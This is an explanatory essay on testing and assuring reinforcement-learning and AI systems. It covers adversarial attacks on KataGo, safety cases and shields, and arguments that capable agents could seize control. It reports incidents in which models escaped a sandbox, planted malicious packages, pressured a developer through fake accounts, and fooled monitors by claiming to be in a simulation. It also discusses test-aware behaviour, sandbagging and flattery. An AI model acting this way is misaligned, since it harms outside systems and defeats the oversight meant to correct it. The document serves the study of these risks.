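In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The program KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it picks moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked the strongest version of KataGo then available with an *adversarial policy*, an opponent trained to make a particular policy fail.

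They started the adversary as a random network and had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random network would lose every game to a superhuman player, so they first trained it against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they moved to a later version or allowed KataGo more search.

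The first adversary was trained with 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The group then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained another adversary.

This adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large group of stones in a closed ring, then captures the whole group because KataGo fails to defend it. It won all 1,048 games against the defended KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7 percent of games when the defended KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 72 percent of games against the original KataGo, even when KataGo examined 10 million positions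 per move.

The adversary loses to most amateurs, but its attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Wang and colleagues report that human experts can carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and co-author of the paper, did so.

The attack worked without anybody understanding KataGo's parameters. The adversary could query the network about any position but could not read its weights. Opacity is a bigger obstacle for defenders than for attackers, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender wants to know that none remains.

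Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can similarly make an image classifier misidentify it. The Go adversary couldn't alter KataGo's input directly, so it had to lead the game into a bad position through a long series of legal moves. This was possible only because each move affects what KataGo faces next.

### Three defenses that failed in 2024

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses for Go programs and beat all of them, even though Go seems a favorable place to build a robust policy. The programs are far better than people, the legal moves are few, and a person can easily teach a novice to avoid the ring attack.

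KataGo's developer had already adopted a defense. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games began from positions based on the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further, its win rate rose from zero to 92 percent, using only 8 percent as much computing as the defense. A different adversary found a new weakness in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo then can't make the recapture it needs, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

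For the second defense, the researchers alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. It still lost often to the last one, and to a new adversary that had not been trained against the intermediate versions. Training the new adversary took less than 5 percent as much computation as training the defended program.

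| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two stones given away | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |

The third defense used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, and this might have made it bad at recognizing large rings. The researchers trained a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached professional level but still lost to ring attacks.

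The first two defenses seem to have failed because the programs learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general. The successful attacks varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the networks did not generalize smoothly between them. Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play. A program that trains only against an opponent that plays the same way may never reach the positions that would expose its weaknesses.

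The defenses did make attacks harder. The new adversary became less effective when the defended program searched more, and no attack on a defended program matched the original attack's success at high levels of search. But a developer who had tested the final program only against the nine earlier adversaries would have wrongly concluded that the weakness was almost gone.

### Building a safety case for a delivery vehicle

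Engineers in other fields don't just report a test score, but write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A method called AMLAS helps them write one for supervised models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to RL as AMLAS-RL.

| Stage | Purpose | What changes for RL |
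|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the learned part must meet | Nothing |
| 2. Requirements | Restate them in terms engineers can build and test | They describe sequences of behavior, not single outputs |
| 3. Data | Make sure data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Plans for training, testing and verification replace fixed datasets |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose the best | The record includes the reward function |
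| 5. Verification | Have a separate team look for failures | The team follows its verification plan and also looks for reward hacking |
| 6. Deployment | Test the whole system and log errors | The log covers the sequence of states around a failure |

The third stage changes the most. Because there is no fixed dataset to inspect, engineers have to examine the source of the data, usually a simulator. The four properties still apply. For example, the simulator must reproduce the vehicle's real dynamics (accuracy) and cover the conditions the vehicle will meet (completeness).

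Each stage produces part of the argument, and the engineers return to an earlier stage after a failure. The developers can't see the verification plan, which makes it harder for them to tune the policy to the final tests, even unintentionally.

The worked example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that carries goods. It starts with 250 units of energy, uses one per time step, and must reach a target while avoiding eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. The engineers required at least a 0.6 probability of arriving before the energy runs out, at most 20 steps in unsafe zones, and collisions with the obstacle in at most 10 percent of missions.

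The policy network takes 48 distance readings and sets the speed of each wheel. The developers ran 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 500 trials with random starting positions and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

| Result | Required | Developers | Random starts | Starts near obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
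| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle, so the team should return to the third stage. The targeted tests found this problem after 1,500 random trials had not.

The results in the table are less conclusive than they look. A success rate of 60.2 percent in 1,000 trials has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3 points, so the true rate could be below 60. For the 250 trials near the obstacle, the margin is about 6 points, so 57.6 percent doesn't clearly show a failure either. To show that the policy passes, the engineers would need many more trials or a success rate further above 60 percent.

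The time limit has a different problem, because it applies to each mission while the test results are averages across missions. If nine missions in ten spent 10 steps in unsafe zones and the tenth spent 70, the average would be only 16 steps, although one mission in ten would far exceed the limit.

A safety case also needs checking for ordinary mistakes. The paper's reward formula, as printed, subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. The trained vehicle rarely hits it, which suggests that the error is only in the write-up, but the same error in the code would have trained the policy to crash.

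### What proofs and runtime checks can add

The verification team also used *model checking*, in which software checks whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a stated property. The real vehicle has far too many possible states for this, so the team described each situation only by the vehicle's status, its remaining energy, and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. They used 5,000 more trials to estimate how often each simplified state led to each of the others, and the software then calculated the chances of success and collision.

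The calculation gave 60.4 percent for success and 5.8 percent for collisions, close to the test results. It is exact, but its inputs are estimates from sampled trials, so it can't show what the policy would do in conditions that the trials left out. It can show patterns over time, such as a tendency to stay near obstacles on a certain kind of route. A proof about the network itself could cover every input in a stated range, but only for properties that someone had expressed mathematically. A limit on wheel speed is easy to express this way, unlike a rule against misleading customers.

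A *shield* checks the policy while it is running and replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one. Imrie and colleagues suggest adding one if the vehicle fails its final tests. This helps with an opaque policy because engineers only need to trust the shield, which can be a short program they fully understand. But the shield must recognize danger in time and have a safe alternative. A delivery vehicle can usually stop, but an agent repairing a company's database can't always stop halfway safely.

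### The argument that some agents cannot be tested

Tests, proofs and shields all rely on a policy behaving the same whether or not anyone is checking it. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that this will not hold for agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people can. Their argument has five steps.

1. Developers give a very capable agent the objective of maximizing its reward over a long period.
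2. People keep the ability to withhold that reward.
3. The agent can therefore expect more reward if it removes people's control, and it will do so if it gets the opportunity.
4. A test that offers a real opportunity is dangerous, because the agent may take it.
5. A test without a real opportunity is uninformative, because an agent this capable could recognize the difference and behave well.

They conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the research center where Cohen was a fellow, describes the problem as finding out whether a system would escape control without giving it the chance to do so.

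A long horizon matters because it can make a risky attempt to take control worth more to an agent than cooperating. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per day and people will switch it off after 30 days. It could instead try to take control, with a 10 percent chance of earning the reward forever and a 90 percent chance of getting nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, cooperating is worth 9.6 and trying to take control is worth 1. With γ at 0.9999, cooperating is worth about 30 and the attempt about 1,000. In this example, the attempt is worth more than cooperating when γ exceeds about 0.9965, which corresponds to a horizon of about 285 days.

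#### Does a policy trained on reward want reward?

The best-known objection is to the third step. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming its goal. Reward determines which computations in the network training strengthens. The finished policy does not have to represent reward at all, and if it never seized control of its reward during training, that behavior was never reinforced. The CoinRun agent, which learned to run right although only the coin earned reward, fits this account.

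One reply is that the argument does not depend on reward. Cohen and colleagues extend it to long-term planning agents in general, because an agent with almost any lasting goal can pursue it better if nobody can interfere. But this reply works only if training produces a lasting goal of some kind, and Turner argues that we cannot tell whether it will from the reward function alone.

Newer evidence suggests that what a policy learns depends on its training. In the tests on OpenAI's o3, the model's choices increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences as RL continued, which counts against a strong version of Turner's view. But Anthropic's Hacker-Opus, trained on tasks that rewarded cheating, showed no sign of seeking reward beyond the current episode, so it lacked the long horizon that makes taking control worthwhile. Turner's objection weakens the claim that a capable RL agent will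 try to remove human control, but it does little to help show that a particular opaque policy will not.

#### How much a passed test is worth

The fifth step is also open to challenge, because an agent may fail to recognize a test. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous agent recognizes the test, and so passes it, 20 percent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the agent is dangerous to about 2 percent. If a dangerous agent recognizes the test 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9 percent. Passing a test gradually becomes weaker evidence of safety as agents get better at recognizing tests, but failing one remains evidence of danger.

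Developers can also test weaker models first, assuming that bad tendencies will appear before the skill to hide them. This is sensible, but it depends on abilities growing smoothly. Developers can also look inside the network, although current methods cannot reliably identify a large model's aims.

One practical objection to the proposed ban is that it too depends on testing, because a regulator would need to determine when an agent has become "sufficiently capable". Ability is easier to measure than intentions, but an agent might deliberately underperform, and evaluators can run out of hard tasks.

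### What Anthropic's audits missed in 2026

Four incidents in 2026 showed how far an agent's behavior can differ from what its developer's audits predict. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models were taking part in hacking exercises built by an outside company. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In seven runs, each lasting 10 to 34 hours, they gained access to real systems unrelated to the exercise.

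In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used access gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary.

In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures and reported that Claude seemed to have believed its targets were part of the simulation. According to a critic's list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company also told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked that statement back.

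The September assessment tested the earlier explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, although the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

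#### Why the audits gave no warning

The audits had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. A model given such a task must either give up or break the limits of the assignment, and nobody had checked which Mythos 5 would do. Tests of other situations provided no statistical bound on its behavior in this one.

The audits did detect a weak signal, however. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting that a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed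 to the model's behavior. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o, when it gave more weight to favorable trial results than to its testers' unease.

Anthropic has since added such situations to its audits. In 150 simulated runs of an impossible hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In other tasks that could not be completed within a sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

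These rates are hard to interpret. The program that ran the tests tried to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. And whenever the newer models did something severely harmful, they had first written, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

These models seem to have behaved worse when they thought they were being tested, which complicates the argument of Cohen and colleagues, who expect a dangerous agent to behave better in a test than in reality. The opposite effect may also exist. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether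 newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being evaluated. If the second explanation is right, newer models' better behavior in tests is a poor guide to what they will do in real use.

The incidents do illustrate the dilemma between safe and informative tests. Anthropic had intended to isolate these exercises from the real internet. It learned how its models would act there only because the isolation failed, and that failure harmed other people's systems.

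#### Would monitors have stopped the models?

Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents to its runtime monitors. New monitors built to detect sandbox escapes caught the behavior reliably, which is unsurprising because they were built after the incidents. An older classifier, designed to block dangerous actions by coding agents, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of an internal research model's. The last figure may be low because that run looked much like a normal exercise.

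A monitor that reviews records afterwards flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor, itself a language model, classified the activity as allowed because Mythos 5 had written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. A shield that is another opaque network can share the errors of the policy it checks, unlike the short program that guards a delivery vehicle.

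### METR's review of Anthropic's safety argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains something close to a safety case for the company's most capable models. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting most of their behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

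Most of these claims, unlike the requirements for the delivery vehicle, don't include a number that a test could prove wrong. They rest partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and partly on its alignment tests. The report acknowledges that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company thinks, and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

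On October 20, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that their best guess was a low risk of catastrophic harm, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

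Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to do well on them. An outside auditor can verify that a company followed its procedure, but that is of limited use if nobody knows whether the procedure works.

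It is also hard to rely on a model's limited capabilities, because tests may not show where the limits are. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because of information from Anthropic. To set a limit by testing alone, METR would have needed more hard tasks, and these become harder to supply as models get stronger.

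## How risk catalogues and position papers sort these risks

Anthropic's audits gave no clear warning about Mythos 5, partly because they had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Testers can only look for failures that somebody has thought of, which is one reason researchers compile lists of AI risks.

Some risk catalogues and position papers group risks by technical cause, and others by the part of the system an attacker targets, the decision a designer made, or the kind of harm people suffer. The same failure can therefore have several names, and some lists have no category for it.

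### Accidents and attacks

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential list, describes five ways a cleaning robot could go wrong. It might knock over a vase because its reward does not mention vases (a negative side effect), or cover a mess so that it no longer sees it (reward hacking). If its owner can rarely check its work, it has to learn from signals that are easier to obtain but less reliable (the problem of scalable oversight). It might push a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting (unsafe exploration), or apply behaviour learned in an office to a factory floor, where it is dangerous (distribution shift).

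"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts five accident risks by cause. Side effects and reward hacking come from a faulty objective, limited oversight from an objective that takes a lot of work to check, and unsafe exploration and distribution shift from the learning process. Limited oversight and distribution shift also affect supervised models, while unsafe exploration requires a learner that acts. Opacity is not one of the five problems. Goal misgeneralization, a later term, would fall under distribution shift.

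Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, assume instead that somebody is trying to make the system fail. They point out that a car with a provably safe driving policy can still crash if an attacker tampers with what it sees. They sort attacks by their effect (exposing the system's secrets, corrupting its behavior or stopping it from working), by the part of the system attacked, and by whether the attack comes during training or use.

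For a driverless car, an attacker could rearrange obstacles on the road or blind the cameras with lasers. False GPS signals could corrupt a reward based on the distance to the destination. The attacker could also alter the stored experience the car learns from, or interfere with the controls so that the car doesn't do what its policy chose.

Behzadan and Munir give three reasons why such attacks are harder to detect in RL than in supervised learning. Engineers often find poisoned training data by looking for a change in the mix of examples, but exploration constantly changes that mix. Rewards may arrive long after the actions that produced them, so a drop in performance is slow to appear. And many policies keep some randomness after training, which makes a manipulated action look like an ordinary one.

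An attacker can also target the moments in a sequence that matter more than others. In one of the experiments reviewed, attackers altered only a quarter of a game-playing agent's observations, at moments when a bad move would be especially harmful. This did as much damage as altering every observation.

The survey's categories cover only failures caused by an attacker, so they leave out the boat that circled a lagoon for points. Its reward was badly chosen, but nobody had tampered with it.

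### Six concerns about society

Whittlestone and colleagues sort risks by the problem each creates for society and government. The table gives their six headings. The last column, which is not part of their paper, shows whether a supervised model could raise the same concern.

| Heading | Main concern | Could a supervised model raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | The system makes more decisions than people can review | Yes, if software acts on its predictions automatically |
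| Safety and reliability | The system learns to avoid a mistake by making it | Not by training on a fixed dataset |
| Reward function design | The reward produces unintended behavior or harms outsiders | Partly, since a badly chosen label can also harm outsiders |
| Data collection | The need for fresh data encourages surveillance | Yes |
| Security and misuse | Attackers manipulate the system or use it to manipulate others | Yes, but RL can also learn by trial which messages persuade |
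| Automation and work | Robots take over manual jobs | Yes |

Their argument about human oversight starts from 2019 European guidelines, which held that AI systems must allow for it. Oversight is fairly easy when a system advises a doctor on one diagnosis, because the doctor can approve or reject the advice. But RL could control a whole process, such as a city's energy supply, through hundreds of small decisions in a very short time. There may also be too much data for anybody to follow, or it may change too fast. If the policy keeps learning, or interacts with other policies that do, the people in charge also have to keep up with its changing behavior.

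People then cannot approve every decision. The European Commission accepted in 2020 that oversight could vary from case to case, with people reviewing decisions afterwards, monitoring the system and intervening, or limiting in advance what it can do. Whittlestone and colleagues doubt that such limits would always be enough. They suggest that society might have to avoid some uses until better oversight exists, but they expect economic pressure against this because waiting for people is slow.

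The argument from continual learning is more specific to RL than the argument from speed and volume, since trading programs with fixed rules also act too fast for anyone to approve each order. One of Anthropic's monitors missed nearly everything Mythos 5 did when it attacked real systems, which supports the doubts about oversight, at least for the most capable agents.

Opacity appears under oversight and safety rather than under its own heading. It is listed under oversight because people may be unable to spot a mistake in time to stop it, and under safety because better explanations would help with testing. This classification treats opacity as something that makes other problems worse, which fits the evidence better than treating it as a separate harm.

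In discussing reward design, Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish a reward that fails to capture what the designer wants from one that captures it but harms other people. For example, a social media company may want engagement and get it by showing users divisive posts. Making the reward match the company's wishes more closely would not help those users. Technical lists of reward failures easily miss this problem because they compare the system's behavior with the designer's intentions.

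They also consider how technical progress could reduce one risk and increase another. With better simulators, fewer policies would need to make their mistakes in the real world, but companies could then develop a system in private and release it with few public warning signs. Methods that need less data would weaken the incentive for surveillance, but would also make RL easier for small malicious groups to use.

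### Four design choices

In their 2022 white paper, Gilbert and colleagues sort risks by the decision that creates them. They argue that the main risks of ordinary machine learning lie in a model's outputs, which people can evaluate afterwards. With RL, the risks come from how designers specify the task, so designers need to consider them in advance.

| Design choice | Example | Named risk |
|---|---|---|
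| Scoping the horizon | How far ahead a car plans | Inappropriate flow |
| Defining rewards | What counts as good driving | Reward hacking |
| Pruning information | Which sensors the car uses | Regulatory capture |
| Training multiple agents | How cars learn to respond to one another | Goodhart's law |

A car with too short a horizon may brake hard just before every stop sign, which wears out the brakes and alarms other drivers. One with too long a horizon may crawl along to save fuel or prepare for traffic miles ahead. The horizon also affects "inappropriate flow", Helen Nissenbaum's idea of information moving into settings where it does not belong, because a system that plans further ahead needs more information. A video app that plans for the next clip needs a viewing history, while one that plans for the next year could benefit from data on when its users sleep, work and feel lonely.

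For rewards, they ask whether a designer is building a dishwasher or teaching a child to wash dishes. A dishwasher cleans to its own standard and people rearrange the kitchen around it, while a child learns to do the task as the household already does it. Designers can remove parts of a reward one at a time to see which ones the policy exploits, but this does not tell them which of the two projects they should pursue.

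#### Two borrowed terms

Economists normally use "regulatory capture" for an agency that comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Gilbert and colleagues apply it to a longer chain of events, in which a company decides which information its system will use and the system comes to dominate its field. People then interact with the system mainly through what its sensors can detect, so public agencies may redesign the field to suit it. Gilbert and colleagues discuss Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone, while Waymo also uses lidar and radar. If camera-only cars filled the roads, a city might repaint its lanes and replace its signs to suit those cars.

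The worry is reasonable, but "lock-in" would describe it better. A city could repaint its lanes after an open vote, without improper influence on any regulator, and a company could capture a regulator whatever sensors its cars had. The process also doesn't require RL, since the white paper presents Tesla's choice as an example from supervised learning. The existing label also draws attention away from the more direct danger that a car that receives no information about pedestrians may hit one.

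Goodhart's law usually means that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Gilbert and colleagues use a narrower version, in which an attempt to control a measure backfires because other agents respond strategically. If the video app's policy shows ten-hour recordings of rain to sleeping users, watch time no longer measures enjoyment, but nobody has responded strategically, so only the usual meaning applies. If video makers then pad their clips because the app favors long ones, the narrower version applies too. Under the usual meaning, reward hacking is itself a case of Goodhart's law, so the table's separate rows for the two ideas overlap.

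Their main example, the flash crash of 2010, fits neither meaning well. The trading programs made one another's behavior worse, but nobody caused the crash by turning a measure into a target. "Cascading failure" would be clearer, and it would also describe the power cuts they fear from RL in electricity grids. Under their proposed precautions, which address cascades directly, designers should show that losses in one part of a system cannot spread, and should tell regulators which simulated conditions the agents trained in.

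Pairing each choice with one risk is also too simple. Gilbert and colleagues warn that a longer horizon could lead a social media recommender to encourage compulsive use, and they call this reward hacking. But their table links reward hacking to the definition of rewards, and links the horizon to inappropriate flow. The example is more convincing than the table, because a recommender's incentive to change its users depends on both the reward and the discount factor.

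The table has no row for opacity. Its strength is that designers can act on it before training starts, when the horizon or the reward is still easy to change.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues proposed recording such decisions in *Reward Reports*, documents that developers would keep updating while a system is in use. Their 2023 paper gives the format six sections.

| Section | What developers record |
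|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when this version of the reward applies |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the measures inside the reward, the measures watched separately, and known failures |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, whether the system can explain its decisions, and how people can contest them |
| Implementation | How the designers built the reward and weighted its parts, and how they collect data |
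| Evaluation | Tests before release, and how well they predict behavior in use |
| System maintenance | When to revise the report, which events force a revision, and a log of changes |

Developers already publish *model cards*, short documents that describe a model's intended uses and test results. Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why issuing a new card with each version is not enough. A series of updates can undo earlier efforts to limit harm. Model cards do not record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would change their minds. And customers often reach a model through an interface that stays the same while the model behind it changes.

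The most useful part of the Reward Report format is probably its separation of measures inside the reward from measures outside it. When a measure becomes part of the reward, a high score on it is weaker evidence that the system is working well. OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update had this weakness. Two successive model cards could both have reported high user approval without mentioning that approval had become part of the reward. A Reward Report would have required OpenAI to record the change and name some other measure to watch.

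#### The BlenderBot 3 example

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot designed to improve through user feedback, in August 2022. Users could mark an answer as biased, inappropriate or out of context, and Meta could use these reactions in later updates. Meta also released the underlying 175-billion-parameter language model with model cards.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report from this material and from correspondence with the designers. They ask questions that matter only for a system that changes: how often Meta will retrain the language model, which outputs would make the company take the chatbot offline, who has a say in its design, and who can veto its public use.

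They also wrote reports for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic control project, and they keep a public collection that others can add to. These examples show that the format can describe quite different systems, but not that companies have adopted it. Showing adoption would require a developer to maintain a report through a series of real updates. Some companies publish part of the same information in other forms. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update described the new reward signal and what went wrong, but it appeared after the release, too late to help anyone question the decision.

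Publishing a reward function can also help attackers. Behzadan and Munir count it among the secrets a developer should protect. In one attack they describe, the attacker knows the target's reward, trains a substitute policy on it, and looks for altered inputs that fool the substitute. In that experiment, more than 70 percent of the altered inputs also fooled another network trained for the same game. A developer could reduce this risk by giving the full report to a regulator and publishing a shorter version, although outsiders could then check less of the report.

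### What research on safe RL counts as a risk

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines which dangers researchers had built into their experiments, whereas position papers reflect what their writers worry about. It draws on 72 papers selected from a search for work on safe or risk-sensitive RL from 2017 to August 2022. It identifies 178 *risk factors*, meaning task features that an agent should avoid or limit, and classifies each by seven attributes, including its source and target.

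| | The agent itself | Other people, robots or agents | The environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of the risk | 11 | 16 | 151 |
| Main target of the risk | 148 | 10 | 20 |

The typical danger in this research is to the robot itself, such as a hole it might fall into. Only 10 of the 178 factors mainly threaten other people or agents, and only 20 mainly threaten the environment. A hospital or city considering RL will usually worry most about harm to others, which these experiments seldom represented.

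The experiments also concentrated on frequent dangers. For 112 factors, the wrong action always led to the bad result. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found no factor with a probability below 1 percent, although they could not determine the frequency of 35 factors. Good results in these tests may therefore be weak evidence that a method can prevent a disaster that happens once in 1,000 attempts. The tasks were also often purely abstract, so 67 of the 178 factors corresponded to no real-world harm.

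Their definition of a risk factor leaves out most of what can go wrong with a learned objective. It covers dangers in the task and dangers the agent meets while exploring, but excludes *policy risk*, their term for the policy choosing one action when another could turn out better. They exclude it because every interesting RL problem contains it. This makes sense for a list of hazards in the environment, but it means that an agent that has learned the wrong goal does not count as a risk factor.

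Reward hacking is hard to include for a mathematical reason. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues define the utility of a step from one situation to the next as

U = R + V

where R is the reward for the step and V is the value of the situation it leads to. A danger met while exploring must have a utility below some threshold. When an agent hacks its reward, R is high, so the step does not count as dangerous unless the designer has separately given the resulting situation a low value. A designer who had noticed the problem might do that, but reward hacking usually exploits something the designer did not notice. They do mention agents that collect endless reward without finishing a task, but as a difficulty in designing rewards and not as one of their 13 types of risk.

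The search ended before most of the work on training language models with RL was published. The results describe one research tradition and give reason not to assume that "safe RL" covers all of RL's safety problems.

### Two broad catalogues

Other researchers have tried to collect as many AI risks as possible, whatever the training method. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), written at the AI Standards Lab, is a catalogue for people who draft technical standards. It pairs sources of risk in general-purpose models, such as large language models, with possible countermeasures, and labels the countermeasures that are still experimental. The entries are in the public domain so that anybody can paste them into a standard.

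*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and classifies them in two ways. The first classification records whether people or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The second sorts risks into seven areas of harm, divided into 24 subdomains.

| Catalogue | Opacity | Reward failures | Feedback |
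|---|---|---|---|
| Gipiškis and colleagues | Interpretability, in the chapter on evaluation | Goal-directedness, in the chapter on agency | "System failures", in a proposed taxonomy |
| Slattery and colleagues | Lack of transparency or interpretability | AI pursuing goals in conflict with human goals | No subdomain of its own |

Under interpretability, Gipiškis and colleagues list risks from the tools used to understand a model, as well as from not understanding it. An explanation may match what users already believe and give them false confidence. An attacker can change an image so that the model's answer stays the same but the explanation changes. A model might also learn to hide its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and they suggest paraphrasing the text to remove the hidden content.

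They separate reward failures more finely than most lists do. They use "specification gaming" for meeting the stated objective in an undesirable way, and "tampering" for interfering with the reward or with the sensors that measure performance. They list goal misgeneralization separately, with the example of a scheduling assistant that learned before the pandemic that its user liked restaurant meetings. When the user later asks for an online meeting, the assistant tries to persuade them that the restaurant is safe.

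Their taxonomy also distinguishes isolated failures from system failures, in which every part works as intended but the combination causes harm. Their examples of system failures are the flash crash and the possible effect of recommenders on political polarization. Many feedback loops also fit this category. The repository has no equivalent, so an entry about feedback has to go under the effects of that feedback, such as filter bubbles or excessive reliance on AI, or under multi-agent risks if several systems are involved.

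Only 7 percent of the lists in the repository mention multi-agent risks. That figure measures how often people write about a risk, not how likely or severe it is. The same caution applies to the finding that 62 percent of the risks arise after deployment and only 13 percent before it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that training can also be dangerous.

### One flattering chatbot under seven schemes

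The GPT-4o update, which flattered users after OpenAI trained it partly on their ratings, is a useful test of these schemes because people broadly agree on what happened. The table shows which category fits it best in each scheme.

| Scheme | Closest category | What the category leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Reward hacking, with some scalable oversight | The decision to release |
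| Behzadan and Munir | None, because nobody attacked the system | Nearly everything |
| Whittlestone and colleagues | Harms from reward function design | How the ratings and other signals interacted |
| Gilbert and colleagues | Defining rewards, leading to reward hacking | Why OpenAI could not see the change in the model |
| Villalobos-Arias and colleagues | None of the 13 types | The flawed reward |
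| Gipiškis and colleagues | Specification gaming, with flattery as an example | The weighting of several reward signals |
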